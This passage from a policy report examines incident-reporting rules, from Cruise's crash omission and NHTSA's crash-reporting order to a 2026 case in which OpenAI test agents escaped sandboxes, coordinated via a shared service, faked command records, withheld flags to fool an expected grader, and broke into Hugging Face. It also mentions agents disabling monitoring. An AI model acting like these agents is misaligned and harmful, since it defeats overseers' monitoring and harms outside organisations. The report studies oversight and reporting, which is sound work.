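General Motors hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel Urquhart & Sullivan to investigate, and Cruise published the findings in January 2024. The firm found no intentional deception (SiliconANGLE, *No intentional deception found in Cruise's handling of October accident*, 2024). It blamed "poor leadership, mistakes in judgment, lack of coordination" and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators (quoted in Fortune, 2024). Cruise had meant to show regulators the full video, but they saw only part of it because of internet trouble (Electrek, *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident*, 2024).

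A bad connection may explain why the officials at the meeting did not see the dragging, but not why Cruise left it out of the written reports, where it could have described it in one sentence. The employees who tried to play the video could also have told the officials about the dragging, the most serious fact about the crash, instead of relying on the video to show it.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023, and the state's utilities commission also suspended Cruise's permission. Cruise then stopped driverless operations nationwide. In September 2024 it agreed to a consent order with NHTSA and a $1.5 million civil penalty (Chapman (2024), in *NHTSA*). Cruise maintained that it had reviewed the crash reasonably and in good faith. But in November 2024 it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence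 a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a further $500,000. The two federal penalties totalled $2 million, which is little for a company of this size, and losing the permits probably cost Cruise much more.

### The rule behind the report

NHTSA first issued its Standing General Order in 2021. It applies only to the 106 manufacturers, developers and operators it currently names, and it covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system can do all the driving, at least in some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and control speed at the same time, but a human must watch the road throughout. The order covers a crash on a public road if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it.

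NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and relaxed several duties. All the deadlines start when a company receives notice of a crash.

| Event | Rule at the time of the Cruise crash | Rule since June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, or a crash involving a pedestrian or cyclist | Report in 1 day, update in 10 | Report in 5 days; a vehicle in the crash, not necessarily the automated one, must have struck the pedestrian or cyclist |
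| Air bag deployment only | 5 days | 5 days |
| Tow-away only | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving; no report for Level 2 |
| Less serious crash of an automated vehicle | Monthly report | Monthly report, with some minor crashes exempt |
| No crashes that month | Report saying so | No report |

The exemption covers crashes with expected damage of $1,000 or less, unless the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. When several companies would otherwise have to report the same crash, usually only one of them now must.

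NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains why the agency dropped the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a notable crash. These reasons are sensible, but Cruise left out the dragging both in its report and when it contacted the agency directly. A five-day deadline would not obviously have helped either, since Cruise still left the dragging out of its ten-day report.

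A change that matters more for a case like this one is that companies now have to update a report only when they receive materially new or different information on certain items. A company that knew on the first day that its car had dragged someone, and left that out, would still be violating the order, which requires full and truthful answers. But it would not have to update the report after ten days, because it would have received no new information. The maximum penalty is $27,874 per violation per day, up to about $139 million for a related series of violations.

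The 2025 version of the order is still current and is due to run until April 2028. Some people had expected the Trump administration to repeal the order, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. In May 2026 NHTSA decided to keep it unchanged and asked the White House budget office to approve the data collection for another three years. The agency also plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

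### How the omission came to light

NHTSA found the omission after it asked Cruise for the video and watched it, according to the agency's statement in SFist's *Feds Issue Consent Order to Cruise With $1.5 Million Penalty* (2024). The decisive evidence came from the car's own cameras, which had recorded the crash before anyone at the company decided how to describe it. Federal law lets NHTSA demand information from anyone about a possible safety defect.

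People outside Cruise also had evidence about the crash. The police and the hospital would have kept their own records of a woman trapped under a car, and she could have described the crash herself. Those records could have contradicted a report of a simple collision, even if they could not show why the software moved the car. A company that leaves something out of a crash report takes a considerable risk, because it cannot know what others have recorded.

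NHTSA routinely reads police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to check that companies report the crashes they should, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026).

### Tesla's late reports

Cruise's first report was on time but incomplete, whereas Tesla has reported crashes late. On 19 August 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into numerous reports that Tesla had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Most were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla submitted many of the reports in a single batch and others over time. It attributed the delays to a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed (NHTSA (2025)).

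In October, NHTSA sent Tesla a long list of questions in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). For each of more than 100 reports, NHTSA asked when Tesla had first received notice and why it reported so long after the crash. It also asked for a list of system outages since August 2021 and an explanation of how Tesla finds out when its reporting tools fail. NHTSA had read about another crash in the *Independent*, a British newspaper, under a headline saying the crash had killed four people, and it asked why Tesla had not reported it. Tesla had until 21 November 2025 to answer. A year later, NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion or imposed a penalty.

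The result may depend on what counts as notice. If the cars failed to transmit their data, Tesla may not have known about the crashes, and the reporting period would not have started. If Tesla received the data but its software failed to identify the crashes, NHTSA has a stronger case, because the order defines notice as information from any internal or external source, in any form, whether or not the company has verified it. Under a similar definition, OpenAI would arguably have had notice of the Medicare intrusion in June, when its systems recorded what the agent did, rather than in August, when its staff found the record.

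### What the crash data can show

NHTSA describes the order as an early-warning mechanism. The agency uses the reports to find crashes worth investigating, and says those on Level 2 systems have informed numerous investigations. The reports are much less useful for deciding which company's cars are safest, for two reasons given on the agency's data page, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*.

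Companies do not have to report how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. They also differ greatly in how many crashes they detect, because some cars send crash data to the manufacturer almost immediately while others send little or nothing. Most Level 2 cars belong to private owners, so a manufacturer without good data may hear of a crash only if the owner complains, and the owner may not mention that the driver-assistance system was on.

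An invented example shows how misleading the raw counts can be.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 1,000 million | 100 million |
| Actual reportable crashes | 200 | 40 |
| Share the company detects | 95% | 25% |
| Crashes reported | 190 | 10 |
| Reported crashes per million miles | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| Actual crashes per million miles | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Company A files 19 times as many reports as Company B, although its cars crash half as often per mile. Even after dividing by miles driven, Company A appears to have almost twice Company B's crash rate. Reported crashes per mile equal the actual rate multiplied by the share of crashes detected, so a company can lower its reported rate by detecting a smaller share of its crashes.

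Investigators could use outside records to estimate roughly what share of its crashes a company reports. Suppose they find 50 crashes through police files and lawsuits, confirm from the cars' data that the system was on, and see that the company reported 40 of them. That suggests the company reports about 80% of its crashes, so if it filed 200 reports, the estimated total is about 250. The true total is probably higher, because serious crashes are more likely to reach both the police and the company.

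The public knows less than NHTSA does because a company can ask the agency to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions its system is designed for, and the written account of the crash. Lambert (2026), in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, found that Tesla files about 85% of all Level 2 reports and withholds the written account in 99.9% of them. General Motors, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs. Lambert accepts that Tesla's large share of reports may reflect more miles driven. His news site, Electrek, matches the published details, such as the city, car model and time, to local news stories about fatal crashes. This can identify a crash, but it doesn't reveal what Tesla told the agency about it.

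### Objections to the order

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), the carmakers' association, objects to continuing the order in its current form and says NHTSA underestimates the work involved. The agency expects about 3,704 Level 2 reports a year and two hours of work on each, but companies must also review crashes that turn out not to need a report. From 2018 to 2022, they sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 injury, death and property-damage claims and notices a year under an older rule. Driver assistance is also spreading, and one form of Level 2 is now available in roughly half of new cars. NHTSA replied that its figures are averages, that companies now have years of practice, and that the new version cuts the total burden from 31,319 hours a year to 19,208. This reply does not fully address the work of reviewing crashes that companies never report.

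The association would prefer to end Level 2 reporting altogether. Failing that, it wants a crash to count only if the system was on within 5 seconds of it, instead of 30. A United Nations rule used in Europe has the same 5-second limit. NHTSA said the longer period allows for the handover between car and driver, and for drivers who are confused about whether they or the car is in control. The agency has the better argument, because a system that gives up control ten seconds before a crash may well have helped to cause it, and a 5-second limit would exclude that crash.

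Carmakers also complain that the data lack context because they leave out the distance driven. They are right, but they could supply the figures themselves. NHTSA declined to require mileage, saying that this would add to the burden and that it can ask for the figures when it investigates. It did so with Cruise, whose consent order required reports on miles travelled, the number of vehicles in operation and software updates (GM Authority's *GM's Cruise To Pay $1.5M Penalty* (2024)).

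Other commenters wanted a stricter order. Some asked for reports of near misses, which NHTSA rejected as too burdensome. Others asked for independent verification of companies' reports. NHTSA said this would delay reports that it needs while the evidence is fresh, and that it already investigates some crashes itself. Delay is a good reason not to verify reports before companies file them, but checking a random sample afterwards would not hold them up. Cruise's omission came to light through a check after filing, although NHTSA chose that crash because it was serious. A random sample would also include crashes that never made the news.

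### Which features would work for AI models

When a chatbot gives bad advice or an agent breaks into a system, there is no wrecked car and usually no police officer at the scene, so the best record is often the developer's own log. In the Medicare case, the government's server could also have provided evidence, but nobody there noticed the intrusion. Nobody outside Anthropic could have seen that its biological filters were off on the contractor platforms.

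Much of the order would still work without physical evidence, and reporting laws for frontier developers could borrow from it. Under its broad definition of notice, a company could not delay the start of the deadline until it had finished investigating. A form with separate dates for the event, the notice and the report would make late detection visible, as the gap between crash and report did at Tesla. The most useful feature is the power to demand the original record, which in an AI case would be the full log of a model's actions, including the commands it ran and the systems it contacted, not just the company's summary.

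That power is of little use if the company has deleted or altered the log. A law could require developers to keep logs for a fixed period and to deposit a cryptographic hash of each log with an outside body on the day the log was made. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. NHTSA rejected proposals for "cryptographic audit ledgers" as outside the scope of crash reporting. That decision is easier to defend for cars, because the police and hospitals keep separate records, than for AI models, where there may be no other record.

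A hash would show that nobody had changed a log, but not that the log was complete. For agents with internet access, a regulator could check completeness by asking a sample of website operators for their connection records and looking for them in the developer's log. This would be the closest equivalent to comparing a crash report with the police file. The check would not work for a harmful conversation with a chatbot, where the only other record may be on the user's device.

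## The Hugging Face break-in: what the law requires developers to report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it linked the break-in to its agents and told the public a day later, but no law clearly required it to report the break-in to any authority. Unlike the crash-reporting order that applied to Cruise, the newer AI laws mostly cover incidents that injure people or do very serious damage, and the break-in probably did neither.

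This was internal deployment. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an experimental model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it offers to the public. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards on both models to measure how well they could hack.

### What the agents did

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether a model can turn a known flaw in a program into a working attack. To prove success, an agent must retrieve a hidden string called a flag. Some tasks may be impossible. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that no model had ever solved 198 of them, and that agents given these tasks were especially likely to look for another way to pass.

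Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to isolate it from the internet and other agents. But the sandboxes shared an internal service for installing software, and the agents discovered they could leave notes for one another there. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

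Within hours the agents worked out how to produce the flag for any task. They held back from submitting it because they expected an automated grader to read their records and fail any agent that had obtained the flag in an unintended way. OpenAI had not set up such a check. While looking for clues about the grader, agents used a flaw in the shared service to reach the internet, found login credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed, and used them to get into Hugging Face's systems.

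About 700 agents joined the attack, although their written reasoning showed that they recognised it was outside their task. They ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face said the intruders had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

### The warnings before the break-in

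OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this behaviour for about six weeks before the break-in, which took place from 11 to 13 July.

| Date | What staff or security tools noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | Agents continue to use the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detects scanning of the internal network; responders trace it to ExploitGym agents and find a message board | On-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
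| 5 July | The shared service has crashed, and responders find that someone has gained administrator access | OpenAI takes it offline, rebuilds it and resumes the tests on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool detects unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Responders begin to stop the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | Staff find Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies connect their investigations |

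Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. It did not yet know that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI discovered this while investigating an alert on 19 July about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's infrastructure. Detection took about nine days, counted from 11 July. OpenAI then notified Hugging Face within a day, much faster than it notified Australia of the Medicare intrusion.

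The 27 June alert is the most revealing of these warnings because staff let the test continue even though the security tool worked and the responders correctly identified the cause. OpenAI acknowledges that on 5 July, eight days after responders found a message board, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand that agents were communicating or why it mattered. To fix this, the responders needed a rule for when to stop a test and whom to tell, rather than more alerts.

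OpenAI also monitored research tests less closely than coding. It checked its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts, mainly when staff used models for coding. The company has since extended this monitoring, and says the present system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may well be true, but the team might still not have stopped the test, since an alert on 27 June did not lead staff to stop one.

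Under a newer rule that addresses this more directly, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. On 19 July, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool itself, more than two and a half hours after the alert but before the shutdown. A pause after 30 minutes would have prevented this.

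### What METR could examine

OpenAI invited METR to investigate. Two METR staff members and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but twice invited the investigators back when they found that their data were incomplete. They analysed about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning and the contents of the main message board, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, although OpenAI provided computing credits that METR valued at about $400,000.

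METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, all about the agents and the test: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid it, whether they worked together, and whether ExploitGym encouraged the behaviour. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the damage, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans to fix the problems. It also excluded the earlier message boards and the later attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. METR did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication.

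METR's work therefore provides strong evidence about how the agents behaved but little about why OpenAI failed to stop them. The account of the missed warnings comes mainly from OpenAI. The company could also redact non-public information, except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stated that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise. It also acknowledged that, when wording and editing its findings, it had considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators.

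Another difficulty was that many records ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so the investigators relied heavily on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. METR found that the reviewing agents made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing. In one case, a reviewing agent did not explicitly say that an attempt to insert code into a Hugging Face repository was malicious and deceptive.

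At least 96 of the records, about 7%, also showed commands or results that an agent had faked by running one command while appearing to run another. The fakes METR found were small tests and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out more convincing ones. OpenAI, by contrast, reported that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR and OpenAI may be describing different logs or different runs. If such fakes can reach a developer's main log, a cryptographic hash would not reveal them, because the entry would already be false when the system recorded it. An investigator would need a second record that the agent could not reach, such as a network traffic log.

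### The incident against California's definition

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. They must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

| Kind of incident under SB 53 | Does the break-in fit? |
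|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or injury | No. Nobody was hurt |
| Harm from a "catastrophic risk" that has come about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident | No. The law counts autonomous cyberattacks among the possible causes, but the harm was far too small |
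| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | Only in part. OpenAI lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The fourth kind is the only one that doesn't require actual harm. Agents did fake records of their actions, and the exception for tests would probably not apply because ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not deception. But the agents were trying to fool an automated grader. Greenblatt (2026), the investigator from Redwood Research, wrote in a summary of the findings that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. To count the faked records as the fourth kind, a lawyer would have to argue that a grader is part of the developer's "controls or monitoring".

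It is harder to judge whether the incident meets the law's requirement of a higher catastrophic risk. OpenAI's own report calls the agents' abilities "a critical shift in the security landscape", which suggests that the incident revealed a greater danger. However, the agents were trying to pass a test, and the law's threshold is mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage. California officials said that the incident did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the research institute GovAI. That is the more natural reading of the law's wording, though not the only possible one.

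New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which also requires outside audits, take effect at the beginning of 2027. Both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that they use essentially the same definition of a reportable incident as California, and that none of the known cases of agents escaping their limits has clearly met it. In one case, Google's Gemini hacked three companies during a test by an outside laboratory. Google told the public nearly two months later, and only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

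A shorter reporting deadline would not have mattered for an incident outside the definition. If the New York and Illinois reporting period had started on 20 July, OpenAI would have met the deadline anyway, because it announced the break-in on 21 July.

These definitions make the duty to report depend heavily on luck. If the same agents had attacked a hospital's network and caused a patient's death, OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control, even though its monitoring would have failed in the same way. A state that wants to learn about weak controls before someone is hurt needs to define reportable incidents by the failure as well as by the harm.

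### The incident against the EU's definition

The EU's AI Act uses one definition of a "serious incident" in two reporting duties. Article 55 applies to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and Article 73 applies to providers of high-risk systems. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

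| Question | Article 55 | Article 73 |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report? | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national authority where the incident happened |
| What is the deadline? | Without undue delay | Usually 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread breach of rights or a disruption of critical infrastructure |
| Does it cover agents in a hacking test? | Disputed | Almost certainly not, because the test was not a high-risk use listed in the Act |
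| Did the break-in cause the required harm? | Probably not | Probably not |

Fischer and Presta conclude that the break-in arguably caused none of the listed harms. The European Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. The incident might count as a harm to fundamental rights if the five customer datasets contained personal information.

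Even if the break-in caused enough harm, Article 55 may not apply. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* explains that the article applies once a developer has placed a model on the market, and OpenAI never released the model that did most of the damage. That argument does not cover the whole case, because OpenAI reports that one agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol executed code on a Hugging Face server and that another copied rows from a private dataset. GPT-5.6 Sol was on sale, although these agents ran it inside a test and with weaker safeguards.

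OpenAI notified the AI Office anyway. It also filed a report about a German wiki that its agents had taken over, which outside researchers, not the company, had discovered. Voluntary notice is useful, but a developer that doesn't admit a duty to report can choose what to include and can stop reporting.

US federal law has no general duty of this kind either. The September explainer *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) lists the rules that might apply in particular cases. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require notice when a breach exposes certain types of personal information. A developer that discovers alarming behaviour in a test may have no clear obligation to tell the public if none of these conditions applies.

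### The EU's questions and California's lawsuit

Authorities have nonetheless used other powers to pursue OpenAI. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, examine models and order corrections. It can also fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm.

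In October the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, revealed that the AI Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the Hugging Face break-in and the three organisations that Anthropic's models had hacked during tests. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The companies had provided documents voluntarily, but the office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

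Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation, but the Commission had not opened a formal one by early December. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could begin in December or January.

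Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act exempts research, and both companies were running tests. Officials could still argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research properly. A case on those grounds would not depend on whether the break-in counted as a "serious incident", so it could end in a fine without settling what developers must report.

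California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The suit relies on the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on the law of public nuisance. Neither requires the state to show that OpenAI missed a deadline under SB 53. Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change its practices, give up any profits from the alleged violations, and pay a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each of the two OpenAI entities he is suing.

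*California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the complaint calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's account of May, June and early July gives that claim some support, since staff had already seen agents communicate, reach the internet and take over an internal service. However, a court might not consider it enough that OpenAI could foresee some kind of escape, which is different from foreseeing an attack on another company.

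Bonta alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but disclosed only 27 publicly. Some of the undisclosed incidents may have been trivial, and omitting those need not have misled anyone. But if the allegation is right, voluntary disclosure left outsiders unable to judge the missing cases for themselves, which is why the power to demand answers matters.

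OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports it had published and to its stronger safeguards (Boone, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, 2026). OpenAI is not alone in having the problem, since Anthropic and Meta both said in the weeks after the attack that their models had hacked real systems during testing (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). But other companies' failures do not explain why OpenAI's staff let the tests continue on 27 June.

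### Proposals to widen the duty

GovAI makes seven recommendations for state and EU reporting rules. Most of them address something that went wrong, or remained unknown, in this case.

| GovAI's recommendation | How it bears on the Hugging Face break-in |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The takeover of OpenAI's internal service, found on 5 July, could have been reportable |
| Cover training, testing and internal use | A developer could not rely on the fact that it had never released the model |
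| Require independent investigation of sufficiently serious cases | Investigators could examine OpenAI's safeguards and response, which METR's agreement excluded |
| Make it easier to tell whose agent did something | Hugging Face announced the intrusion four days before the companies connected it to OpenAI |
| Specify which data developers must keep | METR's records lacked times for individual actions and had small gaps |
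| Try out safe harbours for early, candid reports | A company would risk less by describing its mistakes |
| Require plans to fix failures, check them and share the lessons | An authority could check OpenAI's repairs, which are now for the company to verify |

The first two recommendations would probably have made the most difference. If, for example, a law had required OpenAI to report the 5 July takeover within 72 hours, the report would have been due by 8 July, three days before the break-in. A regulator might not have read it in time to stop the tests, but someone at OpenAI would have had to explain in writing how the agents had gained control of the service. That could have brought the message board to the attention of leaders who had not understood it.

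A near-miss rule needs clear limits, or companies will argue over which events count. It could cover any event in which a model gains access its developer had denied it, reaches an outside system without permission, or interferes with monitoring. The events of late May and early July would both qualify, whether or not anyone was harmed. A later discovery that Bonta cites in his complaint might also qualify. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

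METR has proposed that companies do something similar themselves, by systematically logging such incidents and investigating the most serious ones in depth, including the model's motive and how training produced it. Ideally, independent researchers would conduct or at least review the investigations, The Decoder reports. A company could start without waiting for a law, but it would still choose which incidents to investigate and which findings to publish.

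Congress was considering two approaches in September. One bill would require companies to report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. A Senate proposal would instead impose a duty of care on companies and let the commerce secretary ask them for evidence that they are taking precautions. Under the reporting bill, the government would learn about problems that developers have found. The Senate proposal could also apply to developers that had not looked for problems, if "precautions" included monitoring.

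### Too many reports

Critics of broad reporting duties worry that regulators will receive more reports than they can read, and the Hugging Face case shows how this could happen. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its records expressed clear interest in tampering with those records. If each of these agents had required a separate report, one week of testing would have produced about 260 reports, nearly all describing the same behaviour.

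Grouping incidents by cause would solve most of this. A company would file one report on the actions of 1,200 agents on one message board and update it as it learned more. For a hypothetical example based on the figure in California's complaint, suppose ten developers each had 80 losses of control in a year. Regulators would receive 800 reports, less than a quarter of the number NHTSA expects each year on driver-assistance systems alone. Developers could report minor cases in a monthly summary, as companies do for automated vehicles.

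The number would grow as companies ran more agents and monitored them better. A regulator with a small staff might still struggle, since an AI incident can be much harder to understand than a car crash. METR's three investigators needed six days and a great deal of computing power to answer seven questions about this incident. A regulator would therefore have good reason to investigate only a few cases in depth. Collecting short reports on the others would still be worthwhile, because they could show that the same failure was occurring at several companies, which no single developer could see.

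### Reports as evidence, and safe harbours

Companies also fear that a candid report will be used against them in court. They have some reason to, because in California's lawsuit Bonta quotes OpenAI's own disclosures about agents that interfere with monitoring and about how hard capable models are to supervise. A lawyer might reasonably advise another developer to disclose less.

The usual solution is a legal safe harbour for companies that report incidents. The law could promise, for example, that nobody may use the text of a prompt and honest report as evidence against the company, or that reporting a near miss will not lead to a fine. GovAI recommends piloting such arrangements before adopting them widely, which is sensible because nobody yet knows how developers would respond.

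The invented costs used earlier for Polinsky and Shavell's problem can illustrate what a safe harbour could achieve. Monitoring cost the company 2, and reporting an incident cost it 5. Not reporting an incident cost it 4 on average, because someone else might expose the incident. An audit added 5 to the cost of not monitoring. Suppose a safe harbour halves the cost of reporting to 2.5.

| Rules in force | Does not look | Looks and hides | Looks and reports | Cheapest choice |
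|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 4 | 6 | 7 | Not looking |
| Safe harbour only | 4 | 6 | 4.5 | Not looking |
| Audit of monitoring only | 9 | 6 | 7 | Hiding |
| Both | 9 | 6 | 4.5 | Reporting |

Honest reporting is the cheapest choice only when the safe harbour and the audit are combined. With the safe harbour alone, a company that already knows about an incident does better to report it, but a company that has not looked still saves money by not looking. The audit alone makes the company look, but hiding what it finds is then cheapest. With different numbers, one of the two measures might be enough.

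A very generous safe harbour could leave victims and prosecutors unable to hold a company responsible. The protection should therefore cover only the report, not the events it describes. Hugging Face, for instance, could still sue over the intrusion and demand OpenAI's logs, but could not quote the report that OpenAI gave the regulator. The protection should also lapse if the report is late or leaves out something important that the company knew. Otherwise a company in Cruise's position could omit the worst fact about an incident and still be protected.

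## New York City's hiring-tool audits: a legal duty with little compliance

Since July 2023, New York City has barred employers from using certain AI hiring tools without a yearly outside audit. Researchers who examined 391 employers in the autumn of 2023 found published audits from only 18. Two years later, state auditors reported finding at least 17 problems at companies where the city agency enforcing the law had found one.

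The City Council passed Local Law 144 by 38 votes to 4 in November 2021. Fortune (2021) reported criticism that late changes had weakened it so much that it mostly repeated existing civil rights law. The law was still the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms. It places duties on the employers that deploy hiring tools, but not on the software vendors that develop them. Most of these employers rent their tools from vendors.

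### What the law requires

The law covers software that turns data about a job applicant, or an employee up for promotion, into a score, ranking, category or recommendation, but only if that output "substantially assists" or replaces a human decision. The rules published with the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) limit this to employers that rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other factor, or use it to overrule a conclusion reached another way.

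A covered employer needs a bias audit less than a year old. The auditor must not have helped to develop or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The auditor calculates what share of each group the tool selects, by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two. Dividing a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group gives its impact ratio. If the tool selects 40 of 100 applicants in one group and 30 of 100 in another, the second group's ratio is

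0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75.

US regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a reason to investigate an employer for discrimination, a convention known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, although other discrimination laws still apply.

The employer must post a summary on its careers page with the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of applicants, and the rates and ratios for each group. It must also tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. These applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation.

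The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. It keeps no central collection of audits, so anyone who wants to compare them must search employers' websites one by one.

### Eighteen audits among 391 employers

Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 Cornell University students do that search. In October and November 2023, the students spent up to 30 minutes looking through each employer's website and job listings as an applicant would. The researchers then checked the students' findings and wrote to the employers to ask about anything the search had missed. Of the 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to applicants, and 11 had posted both. Among the 267 employers with openings in the city at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

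The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a hiring tool, or may have used one in a way the law does not cover. Others may not have known about the law, may have been waiting for an auditor, or may have kept an audit private. Outsiders cannot tell these cases apart, a problem Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They could count the employers that complied, but not those that should have complied and didn't. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

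Most employers in the sample hire Cornell graduates, so the results may differ for shops and warehouses. The students also did not submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers emailed to applicants.

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8, which is suspiciously few. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below that level, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Such selective posting could explain the difference. If half of 100 audited tools fell below 0.8, and employers posted 40 of the good results and one of the bad ones, 98% of the published audits would show tools at or above 0.8.

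Employers have a financial reason not to publish a bad ratio. Wright and colleagues estimate that ignoring the law costs at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 is evidence that rejected applicants or a federal agency could use in a much larger lawsuit. The federal threat may have weakened since. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) accuses the Trump administration of attacking a basic civil rights protection against unfair hiring screens. But JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* says employers can still be liable under state law for a tool's discriminatory effect, so publishing a bad ratio remains risky.

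### The Comptroller's audit of the enforcer

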